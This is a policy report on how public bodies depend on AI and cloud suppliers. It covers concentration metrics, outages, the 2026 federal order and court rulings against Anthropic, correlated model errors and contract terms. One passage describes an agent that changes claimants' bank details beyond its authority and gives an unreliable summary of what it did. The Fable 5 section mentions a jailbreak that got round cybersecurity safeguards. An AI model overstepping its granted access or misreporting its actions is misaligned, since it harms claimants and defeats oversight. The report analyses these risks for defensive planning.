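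Public internet records reveal some suppliers without anyone's cooperation. For its *Data dive*, Computer Weekly checked the records of 19 UK government departments and 10 councils to see who handles their email, which outside services can send mail in their name and who owns their internet addresses. It counted 2,823 connections, including 466 to Microsoft's cloud, 264 to Google's and 137 to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another 1,894 led to government or local infrastructure. This method can't detect a model that a supplier calls from its own servers, and the number of connections is a poor guide to how much a service depends on a supplier.

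The *Data dive* found that the big companies mostly do different jobs. Microsoft handles much of the routing and staff identity, while Google's role is mainly in verification and login. A department that uses both may therefore need both to be working, so adding suppliers can make a service less reliable. If a service needs three suppliers at once, and each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others, the service works 99.7% of the time. That means about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 for a single supplier.

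### What contract lists leave out

Contract lists name the company that is paid, which is often not the one that runs the service. AWS was HMRC's fourth-largest technology supplier in 2024–25, with £93 million of direct revenue, according to Computer Weekly's *Flaws in government procurement show in HMRC £473m AWS award*. Capgemini, which ranked first, and Accenture, which ranked third, both resell AWS, Google and Microsoft cloud services. The ranking doesn't show how much of HMRC's payments to Capgemini and Accenture went on AWS.

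Contract lists can also make a market look more varied than it is. Horton's *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (2025) reports that small and medium-sized firms won 44% of 2023/24 spending through G-Cloud, the UK government's marketplace for cloud services. But Chad Bond, an executive at one such firm, told Horton that the government had traded "one form of lock-in for another" by moving from a few big contractors to a few big clouds. If the small firms run their products on those clouds, the 44% figure is little help in identifying who could stop a service.

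### What a Dutch algorithm register left out

Registers of public algorithms list tools one at a time, so readers may not notice that two suppliers' tools use the same model. They also tend to leave out the ordinary cloud and login services that the tools need. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied how much one Dutch city's register reveals about Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies fixed legal rules and has no trained model, but the city still has to know who runs it and how it could fail.

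The study combined the register with a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst names the losses to prevent and maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for actions that would be dangerous to take or to leave out, and works out how they could lead to a loss. Eight people took part: four city staff, two from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated a draft map based mainly on the register, and the researchers merged the six versions.

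City staff added the politicians who commission the tool and approve it. Civil society staff added ways to complain outside the city, such as the data protection authority and the courts, and asked what was in the incident reports that went to the developer, Bizzomate. From the merged map, together with an internal rights assessment that the city shared, de Troya and colleagues worked out four ways the system could fail:

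- A caseworker trusts a result based on outdated records and refuses someone who is eligible.
- The claimant complains, but the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody looks at complaints together, the developer never learns of a recurring fault.
- The ombudsman can't check how Avola applies the law, because the rights assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them.
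- Critics can't prove a fault in court, because the city doesn't track error metrics. Its assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached".

De Troya and colleagues inferred these failures rather than observing them. No caseworkers, claimants or developers contributed to the map, so it probably has gaps. All four failures concern the correction test, and none involves Bizzomate closing or its software going offline, even though another company has since bought Bizzomate. The same method could cover the continuity test if the city listed "eligible people go unpaid" as a loss and invited its technical staff and suppliers to the workshop.

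### Measuring concentration

Once a public body has mapped its services, it can calculate how many of them depend on the same company:

concentration = critical services that stop if the company stops ÷ all critical services

Here, a service stops if it has no working substitute by the end of its maximum tolerable outage. Losing something its duties don't require, such as a chatbot, doesn't count as stopping.

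Suppose a city has 20 critical services, each with one main contract. Its dependency maps show that 14 of the services use one company's models. None of the 14 has a substitute, so the concentration is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The contract list still looks reasonably diverse because the city buys the models through three resellers, which hold five, five and four of the contracts. The largest contractor on the list holds only five, or 25%.

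The city can reduce this figure without changing its contractors. If four of the 14 services have successfully tested a switch to another company's model, only ten services stop and the concentration falls to 50%. The figure also depends on how long the original model is unavailable, so the city should report it for both a short outage and a permanent withdrawal. If three of those ten services can last only a day without the model and the other seven can last two weeks, a two-day outage stops 15% of the city's services, while a permanent withdrawal stops 50%.

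The city should repeat the calculation for every company on its maps, including cloud and identity companies. The results can add up to more than 100%, because one service may need several companies. If 16 of the 20 services run on the same cloud, that cloud's concentration is 80%, and the cloud company is a bigger problem for the city than the model company.

The city can also apply the measure to an event that affects several companies. The *Data dive* found that 28 of the 29 UK bodies it surveyed use suppliers subject to US law, so switching between American companies wouldn't protect them from a US government order. Opinions differ on how likely such an order is. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is "highly sceptical" that the US would switch off digital services in Europe or the UK, according to the House of Lords Library. The concentration figure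 measures how much would stop, so the city has to judge the likelihood separately.

### Evidence on cloud and models in government

No government appears to publish this measure. The available figures cover spending, contracts or hosting, and are much better for cloud services than for AI models.

In the UK, 95% of central and local public bodies spent money with the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, as Stan (2026) reported in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*. Those companies and their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion paid to major technology suppliers. Yet a parliamentary committee estimates that the government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). The £9.9 billion probably includes much software and consultancy, while the £1 billion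 estimate may miss cloud services that agencies buy as part of other purchases.

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that AWS and Microsoft account for as much as 80% of the government's cloud purchases, but that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence". The UK competition authority, the CMA, found in July 2025 that the two companies had roughly 80% of the whole UK cloud market, according to the Computer Weekly opinion article *Why the CMA must act now on cloud*. The CMA recommended giving them a legal status that would allow stricter rules, but Stan reports that it later chose voluntary commitments instead.

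Audit offices have found that governments often lack basic data on the technology they buy. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) puts UK digital spending at £14 billion a year or more, based on outside estimates, because the government couldn't supply a precise figure. Dutch ministries reported 1,588 cloud services to the national auditor, the Algemene Rekenkamer, but didn't know what type of cloud 26% of them used (*Het Rijk in de cloud*, 2025). The ministries had not done the required risk assessments for two thirds of the most important services. US federal spending on cloud contracts has grown from $2.3 billion to over $10 billion a year in about a decade, but the Government Accountability Office considers the contract data imprecise because of how agencies classify purchases.

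*Technology dependence from scale economies* (Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi, 2026) is the widest comparison, examining where 23,876 public digital services in 158 countries are hosted. It estimates that US companies' clouds host 51% of those in the UK, 49% in Japan, 26% in Italy and 1% in South Korea. The UK's 51% is compatible with the 95% in the spending data, since a council that keeps one minor service on AWS counts fully towards the 95%. Hosting is the better indicator of dependence, though it doesn't show which services have a substitute.

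For models, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) finds that a few commercial providers dominate some uses, including translation, programming and legal work. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. Its data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, and government use may be quite different. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, Microsoft was the AI supplier named most often in 2025, but only 29.2% of the reports that mentioned AI named any supplier.

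*Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in UK local authorities, puts Microsoft's contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times those of Palantir, in second place. These figures are contract values and, like HMRC's list, don't show when a supplier's products are bought through a reseller. Staff in the study complained that they had few suppliers to choose from.

James Benford of the UK's Office for National Statistics told a conference in London that he saw more concentration among cloud providers than in AI. A public body that buys several models through one cloud would therefore still be exposed where concentration is probably highest. If that cloud failed, all the models would become unavailable.

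## How AI components fail or are withdrawn

Every caseworker in the example office knows about a cloud failure within minutes. But if the model starts misreading bank statements, the screens look normal, and the office may only find out months later, when claimants begin to win appeals. A plan that covers only outages won't help with errors of this kind.

### Seven failures and their signals

Engineers tend to sort failures by cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) divided 156 severe incidents in services that run language models into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the engine that runs the model, and operations. These categories are useful to the company making the repair, but a benefits office can't see inside its supplier's systems. The office observes the symptoms of a failure and has to plan around how long it lasts.

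| Failure | What staff notice | How long it lasts | Signal that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Error messages | Minutes to a day or so | A test request that the office's software sends every minute |
| Silent degradation | Nothing | Until someone measures it | More errors on a fixed set of closed claims |
| Changed or retired model | Different answers, or an error that never clears | Permanent | The model's version in the logs, and the supplier's retirement notices |
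| Withdrawal by law or politics | Access ends | Weeks, or for good | An official order or a supplier's announcement |
| Supplier's own safety pause | Access ends, or a promised model doesn't arrive | Until the supplier is satisfied | The supplier's incident notices |
| Agent acting beyond its authority | Often nothing | Until someone reverses the effects | Changes in the log that nobody asked for |
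| Same error across agencies | Nothing inside any one agency | As long as the agencies share the fault | One person's complaints to several agencies |

Silent degradation is a fall in output quality while the system still appears to work. Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 8%. If caseworkers still detect 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly change 1% of correct ones, the office's wrong decisions rise from 395 to 572 a week, and overrides rise from 295 to 412. A single week's override rate is weak evidence of degradation, but a jump that size in a steady service is worth investigating.

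A fixed test set gives a clearer warning. Every week, the office can run the AI on the 2,000 closed claims from its pre-launch trial. This takes no caseworkers' time, and the number of wrong recommendations would rise from about 100 to about 160. The office should compare the results claim by claim, because a changed model can correct 30 old errors and make 30 new ones without changing the total. The office still needs second decisions on recent claims, because the test set won't show problems that come from the claims themselves, such as a new kind of payslip that the model can't read.

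Suppliers also routinely replace and retire models. If the office's software specifies an exact model version, retiring that version has the same effect as a permanent outage. If it specifies an alias such as "latest", the software keeps working, but its recommendations may change overnight.

A supplier that finds its model behaving dangerously can pause training, delay a release or stop running the model for customers. Only stopping the model interrupts the office's service immediately. A delayed release can cause problems later if the office's current model is due to be withdrawn before the new one is released. So the office should check exactly what the supplier has paused or stopped before it switches to anything else.

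Agents can do harm without producing an error message. Suppose the office lets an agent update claimants' addresses, using a login that can also change bank details. The agent reads a letter that mentions a new account and changes the bank details too. Its own summary is weak evidence of what happened, because the model that made the changes also wrote the summary. The office needs a log kept by separate software, and someone has to compare the logged changes with those that claimants and caseworkers requested.

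### How often AI services go down

People report far more AI outages than they did in early 2025. Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed 471 days of US reports to Downdetector, a website where users report service problems. It counted six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Each service's days are counted separately, so a day on which two services failed counts twice.

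The increase is probably real, but its size is doubtful. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* defines a major disruption day as one on which a service gets more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. A service that normally gets few reports can pass that threshold more easily. If the median covers the whole 471 days, a service that gained users quickly would also have more disruption days in 2026 just because more people were there to report problems. Claude's 39 days therefore don't show that it was down twenty times as often as ChatGPT.

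Suppliers publish measurements of their own. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected their figures for the 90 days to early September 2026:

| Service | Reported uptime | Downtime over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 8 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| Claude's website | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Anthropic's API | 99.5% | 11 hours |

The API figures matter most to an office with its own application, because an API is the connection through which other software uses a model. All of them are averages over many models and types of customer, and the companies that report them have an interest in looking reliable. Notebookcheck also found that the official status pages regularly lag behind what users see. An office would learn more by recording its own failed requests.

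The two kinds of data cover different months but could be consistent. Thirteen hours of downtime spread over 39 days would be 20 minutes a day, enough to produce a burst of complaints every day. Interruptions like these are only a nuisance for the example office, which can go a week without its model.

Failures at several suppliers at once are more worrying. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages within a few hours, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Gemini stayed up. Anthropic's main incident ran from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC. OpenAI said a routing error had kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 14:43 until a fix at 15:17. Somebody who relied on ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could therefore have lost both for about half an hour.

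The companies gave separate explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Some coverage blamed a Microsoft cloud region, but Microsoft's public record showed no incident there that day. Nobody has confirmed or ruled out a common cause, and customers can't easily check which computers their suppliers share.

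### Ordinary failures that stop the AI too

In November 2026 two large failures that had nothing to do with AI disrupted email and air travel within a day of each other. The first began on 12 November, when Microsoft's email service stopped working for many users. The outage also affected other services, including Copilot. In its preliminary report, Microsoft traced the problem to a software defect in the servers through which requests enter its network. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that the defect had been there since July without causing trouble. It caused the outage only when about 14% of the servers were unavailable for an unrelated reason and Microsoft's systems moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the same servers as email.

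When servers stopped responding, automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of servers were unresponsive. Restarting them helped only briefly because the waiting traffic could overwhelm them again, according to Case in *When the network takes your journey down*. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* notes that a mechanism that should have contained the fault also failed, but no email was lost.

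The Microsoft outage lasted nearly 24 hours according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*, and more than 24 according to IBTimes UK. The example office set a one-day limit for losing caseworkers' login and email, and it has no substitute for either. A similar outage would therefore bring the office to its limit even if the AI component still worked. Government agencies reported problems during the Microsoft outage, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft outage LIVE* (2026).

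On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours because its communications network had become unstable. Its initial investigation found excessive data traffic linked to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where a contractor had been installing a router. The trouble affected 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. Blocking the two sites helped stabilise the network. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and they landed safely because some radio and radar links still worked. The FAA said it had no evidence that AI was involved, but at its briefing the next day it was still looking for the root cause.

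In both cases a local problem spread through equipment that many services shared. The Microsoft failure is more relevant to backup planning, because sending work to the remaining healthy servers made things worse. Something similar could happen if one AI supplier failed and all its customers switched to the same alternative in the same hour.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

On 27 February 2026, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". In the same post, he gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*).

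The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking people out of targeting decisions, but it wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that a private supplier shouldn't dictate how the military uses technology it has bought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not in good conscience agree to this demand. Trump accused the company of endangering troops.

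For most agencies, the post was the only notice. The Pentagon had threatened Anthropic earlier that week, but a civilian department had little reason to expect to lose a chatbot over an argument about weapons. In April the government had still issued no general instructions for carrying out the order, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Agencies had to decide for themselves whether to stop "immediately" or take "six months". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) stopped shortly after the announcement, whereas NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline.

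| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | A chatbot that thousands of staff used to summarise, draft and translate | Moved the chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | Writing software, by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and began testing Grok |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | General access across the department | Switched Claude off at once |
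| OPM | Summaries, drafting and decision support, all still on trial | Stopped, and expected no effect on its work |
| International Trade Administration | Planned automation of analytical reports | Stopped |

The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* lists HHS among the agencies switching to competitors such as OpenAI, but doesn't name the product HHS chose. HHS told staff that it was disabling Claude, and began mapping its dependence on Claude only after the shutdown. According to FedScoop, HHS said in a later email that the shutdown was temporary and asked the technology heads of its divisions to identify what depended on Anthropic and what the alternatives were, without changing anything yet.

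The change seems mainly to have inconvenienced staff. A Treasury spokesman said the move had gone easily. State Department staff kept their chatbot, although it now used GPT-4.1, which The Decoder called outdated. Administration spokespeople had reason to play down any trouble the president's order caused, but the uses they described were also easy to replace. An engineer, for example, can quickly switch to another coding tool. None of the uses in the table decided people's claims, so the episode is weak evidence of how a benefits service would have coped.

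Replacing Claude would have been harder for the Department of Veterans Affairs, because its cybersecurity centre used the model inside another company's product, which ran on Amazon's cloud. The department would have had to wait for that company to change the model. It didn't answer FedScoop's questions about how it would phase Claude out.

### The court rulings

On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

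In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government's supply chain designation of the company was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. The Pentagon's risk assessment also rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have cleared up, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The law in that case applies only where an adversary might sabotage a system, and the judge held that a supplier enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith is not such an adversary.

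On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The test is what a supplier does to the product's function, not why, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court also relied on the company's ability, in theory, to send out updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version after delivery. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

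The order has therefore softened only in part, with one designation gone. The other remains in force, and agencies may still require contractors to certify that they don't use Claude and to remove it from covered work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

The courts were too slow to protect continuity. Even the preliminary injunction came four weeks after Trump's post, but the example office can do without its model for only one week. The August ruling came exactly six months after the post, when agencies that had used the whole phase-out period were due to finish.

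The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other suppliers. OpenAI's chief executive told staff in February that the company would push for the same limits on surveillance and weapons, so an agency that replaced Claude with an OpenAI model may have moved to a supplier that could end up in a similar dispute. The point about updates also applies outside defence, because a company that hosts a model can usually change what the model will and won't do. A benefits office has the same reason as the Pentagon to want to know when that happens.

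### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. This gave customers a few hours' notice at best.

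Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), although an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued an export-control directive. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. The government's concern is understandable because Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. A reliable jailbreak would have given anyone with Fable 5 something close to Mythos 5.

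Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. It also argued that no supplier can prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard industry-wide would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

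Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. On 1 July the company restored Fable 5 on its own platforms, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and Mythos 5 also returned.

If the example office had relied on Fable 5 alone, it would have been without its AI for 19 days. With 6,500 claims going undecided each week, the backlog would have reached about 17,600. Ordinary outages would take around ten years to add up to 19 days at the rate of downtime Anthropic reports for its API, so an office that judges its supplier by uptime is monitoring the smaller risk.

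In June the office could have switched to Opus 4.8, from the same supplier, but another model from that supplier would not have helped a US agency in February. A model from a different company would have helped both times. The office would need to test any substitute before using it on real claims. The National Law Review warned companies that switching might require new checks on data handling and validation. It also pointed to the risk for software that automatically adopts the newest model. An office using such software might have moved to Fable 5 without choosing to, then lost access to it.

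The directive also matters to the debate over whether the United States would ever switch off digital services in Europe. It covered every foreign national, so a British or German benefits office would have lost both models even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. It affected only two models for less than three weeks, and its stated purpose was security. Still, it happened in an afternoon, and nobody consulted the foreign public bodies that might have depended on those models.

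### The same mistake in several agencies

A model can also fail one person several times while it is running normally. Suppose the benefits office refuses the claimant whose loan from her mother the model counted as income. The housing office uses the same model on the same bank statement and refuses her as well. The second refusal seems to confirm the first, but it repeats the same mistake.

Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply to both offices, and each office's AI wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, 950 people get one wrong refusal and 25 get two. If the two systems always make the same errors, 500 people get two wrong refusals and nobody gets just one. Both cases produce 1,000 wrong refusals, 500 at each office, so neither office would see anything unusual in its own figures. But someone who loses both her income and her housing support is in far more trouble than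 someone who loses only one of them.

Buying from different suppliers should spread errors out, but only if their models go wrong on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

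Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared a base design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A public service that contracts with two suppliers can apparently still get nearly the same mistakes from both.

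Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who use models to rank job applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% would get none, because every employer would pick the same people. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but the employers' decisions were still far from independent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

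In another version of the simulation, in which employers competed for staff, a shared model made applicants who got jobs more likely to get one they wanted, because several employers made offers to the same people, who could then choose. This advantage doesn't carry over to benefits, because an eligible claimant gains nothing when two agencies both approve somebody else, and she can't apply to a competing benefits office if her own refuses her.

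More recent models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer.

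The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote did much better than a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that consensus doesn't make models more reliable is therefore a little too strong. An agency should use the best model for its work if it knows which one that is, but otherwise it could still gain from a vote.

Some of the agreement in these studies comes from flaws in the tests. A few of the Colombian questions referred to documents that the models hadn't received, and one contained contradictory figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. In public services, different models can likewise all reach the same wrong result if a claim form contains a misleading question or official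 guidance misstates the law.

The published percentages for exam questions are also hard to apply to benefit claims, because a claim usually ends in either a grant or a refusal, and two models that are both wrong about such a claim will always agree. The office needs to know how often a second model fails on the claims that the first one gets wrong. It can measure this on its 2,000 closed claims, about 100 of which its current model gets wrong. If the second model's errors were independent and equally common, it would miss about five of those 100. If it misses 60, it can flag at most 40 of the errors, and it will probably also question some correct recommendations.

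Agencies need to cooperate to find a mistake they share. They could each run the same 100 invented claims through their systems and compare the results, without exchanging anyone's records. An ombudsman or an advice charity may notice the problem sooner, because a woman refused by two agencies over a loan from her mother would bring it both letters.

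## Buying AI so that the supplier can be replaced

The example office can go a week without its model. To switch to another company's model within that week, it needs a security approval, a working connection and evidence that the new model handles claims well enough. Nobody can arrange all of that from nothing in a week, so the office has to prepare while its present supplier is still working normally, preferably before it signs the contract.

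### What ties an agency to its supplier

Changing the model is often quick. When the Pentagon had to remove Claude from its classified networks in 2026, a source close to Palantir, which hosted it there, called it simple to swap one model for another, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The slow part was everything people had built around the model. In a benefits office that would include:

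- **Prompts and tests.** A prompt is the written instruction that a language model receives with each task. Staff who have spent months adjusting the wording to one model's habits may get worse results from the same wording in another. Their tests may also cover only the mistakes that the old model used to make.
- **Data formats.** Software that searches documents often stores each passage as a list of numbers produced by a particular model. Another company's model can't use those numbers, so the office has to convert every document again.
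- **Integrations.** The AI component connects to the case database, the letter system and the staff login, and someone has to rebuild and check each connection.
- **Staff habits.** Caseworkers learn which outputs need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.
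- **Security approvals.** Kahn says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Approvals can also tie an agency to a cloud company. US agencies rely on a programme called FedRAMP to approve the security of cloud services, which often takes a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for approval, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

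These ties can let a supplier charge more. Suppose that moving to another supplier would cost the example office £300,000 in staff time, testing and approvals, and that the office expects to use the AI for three more years. Its present supplier could charge up to £100,000 a year more than an equally good rival before moving would save money. Halving the cost of moving would also halve this maximum premium, so preparing to leave can save the office money even if it stays.

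### The one-dollar deals

In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US agencies, launched a scheme called OneGov to buy technology centrally at a discount. AI companies offered their products for almost nothing. The prices have since begun to change:

| Product | Introductory price | Present terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off the price per token, until 31 December 2028 |
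| Claude | $1 | 40% off the price per token |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | The same price, until 28 February 2027 |

Suppliers measure use in tokens, which are fragments of text. The ChatGPT terms began on 1 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* covers the Claude deal, which GSA announced exactly eight months after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Google has extended its offer twice, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

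GSA's reason for the low prices was that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. That is sensible, and the new ChatGPT and Claude deals have no minimum spend, so an agency can stop at any time. But by the time it wants to stop, its staff may have organised their work around the product. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, has said that prices will "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Charging by the token also makes bills harder to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

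The prices in this example are invented. If the example office uses 50,000 tokens per claim and pays £4 per million tokens, the AI costs 20p a claim, or £104,000 a year, and a 50% discount saves £52,000. Going back to deciding every claim by hand would take 93 more caseworkers, which at £40,000 each would cost about £3.7 million a year. The office would therefore accept a very large price rise before giving up AI altogether, so the price stays down only if the office could actually move to a rival supplier.

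### Contract terms and what they protect

The US government has two sets of rules on this. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, sets out the general policy. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

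GSA's own contract clause is more detailed. GSA issued a draft in March 2026, which industry heavily criticised, then a revised draft in June and the final version on 28 September. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's purchasing regulations that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The deadlines below come from that article and from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

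| Term | What it protects against | What the US rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Recommendations that change overnight | GSA: 30 days' written notice before the contractor adds or replaces a model, and notice within 7 days of a change that makes outputs materially worse |
| Notice of retirement | Software that suddenly stops working | GSA: the contractor tells the agency within 5 business days of hearing from the model's maker |
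| Fixed versions | Updates that nobody has tested | M-25-22: encourages agencies to require that new versions meet a standard first, or that the supplier return to the old one |
| Export | Losing documents, prompts and past outputs | GSA: export in open or standard formats that other software can read |
| Rights to code and models | Paying again for work already done | M-25-22: lists rights to code and models produced under the contract among the protections to include |
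| Incident notice | Learning of a breach from the news | GSA: notice within 72 hours, then daily updates |
| Audit and test access | Relying on the supplier's own figures | M-25-22: the agency tests with its own data, which the supplier shouldn't be able to see |
| Continued service during exit | A gap between suppliers | M-25-22: the agency plans the transfer with the supplier as soon as it decides not to renew |

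Several of these are weaker than they look. A supplier can still retire a fixed version, and the five-business-day deadline only requires the contractor to pass on whatever notice the model's maker gives, which could be short. An office should ask for a minimum period before any retirement during which the old and new models are both available. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide 30 days of this overlap for major versions and 15 for minor ones. Legal 500 describes the final duty, where another company retires the model, as best efforts to provide access to the successor model.

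Export rights depend on what counts as the government's data. The March draft counted logs and metadata as system outputs, which belong to the government, but the final clause excludes logs and metadata, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors must provide an audit trail that summarises the steps a system took, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A benefits office's contract should also explicitly require a record of which model version handled each claim, because without one the office can't find the affected claimants when a version turns out to be faulty.

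Prompts can belong to the office or to the contractor. Those the office writes and submits count as its data, but contractors keep the configurations, workflows and scripts they already had or developed for many customers. An office that relies mainly on a reseller's standard prompt will lose that prompt when it changes supplier.

The deletion rule can also cause an agency to lose a model it owns. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it custom-built for the government, including the parameters of a model it has adjusted on the agency's data, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. This protects claimants' privacy, but an agency that forgets to collect its adjusted model before the contract ends loses it. Collecting the model may not help much either, because the adjustments are often useless without the supplier's underlying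 model.

GSA's clause covers only GSA purchases of large language models and similar systems. A conventional model that scores claims for fraud would probably fall outside it, so the agency buying it would have to write its own terms under M-25-22.

No contract can make a supplier keep serving an agency after a government order like those of 2026. The US government has also been making it easier to drop suppliers. A clause that GSA announced in July lets it remove a product from a contract over supply-chain risks, according to Mondaq's *GSA Introduces New Provision And Clause On Supply Chain Risk Monitoring* (2026). Under the AI clause, it can suspend use of a model at any time. These powers protect agencies from a dangerous product, but an agency also needs a replacement ready to protect the claimants whose files the product was processing.

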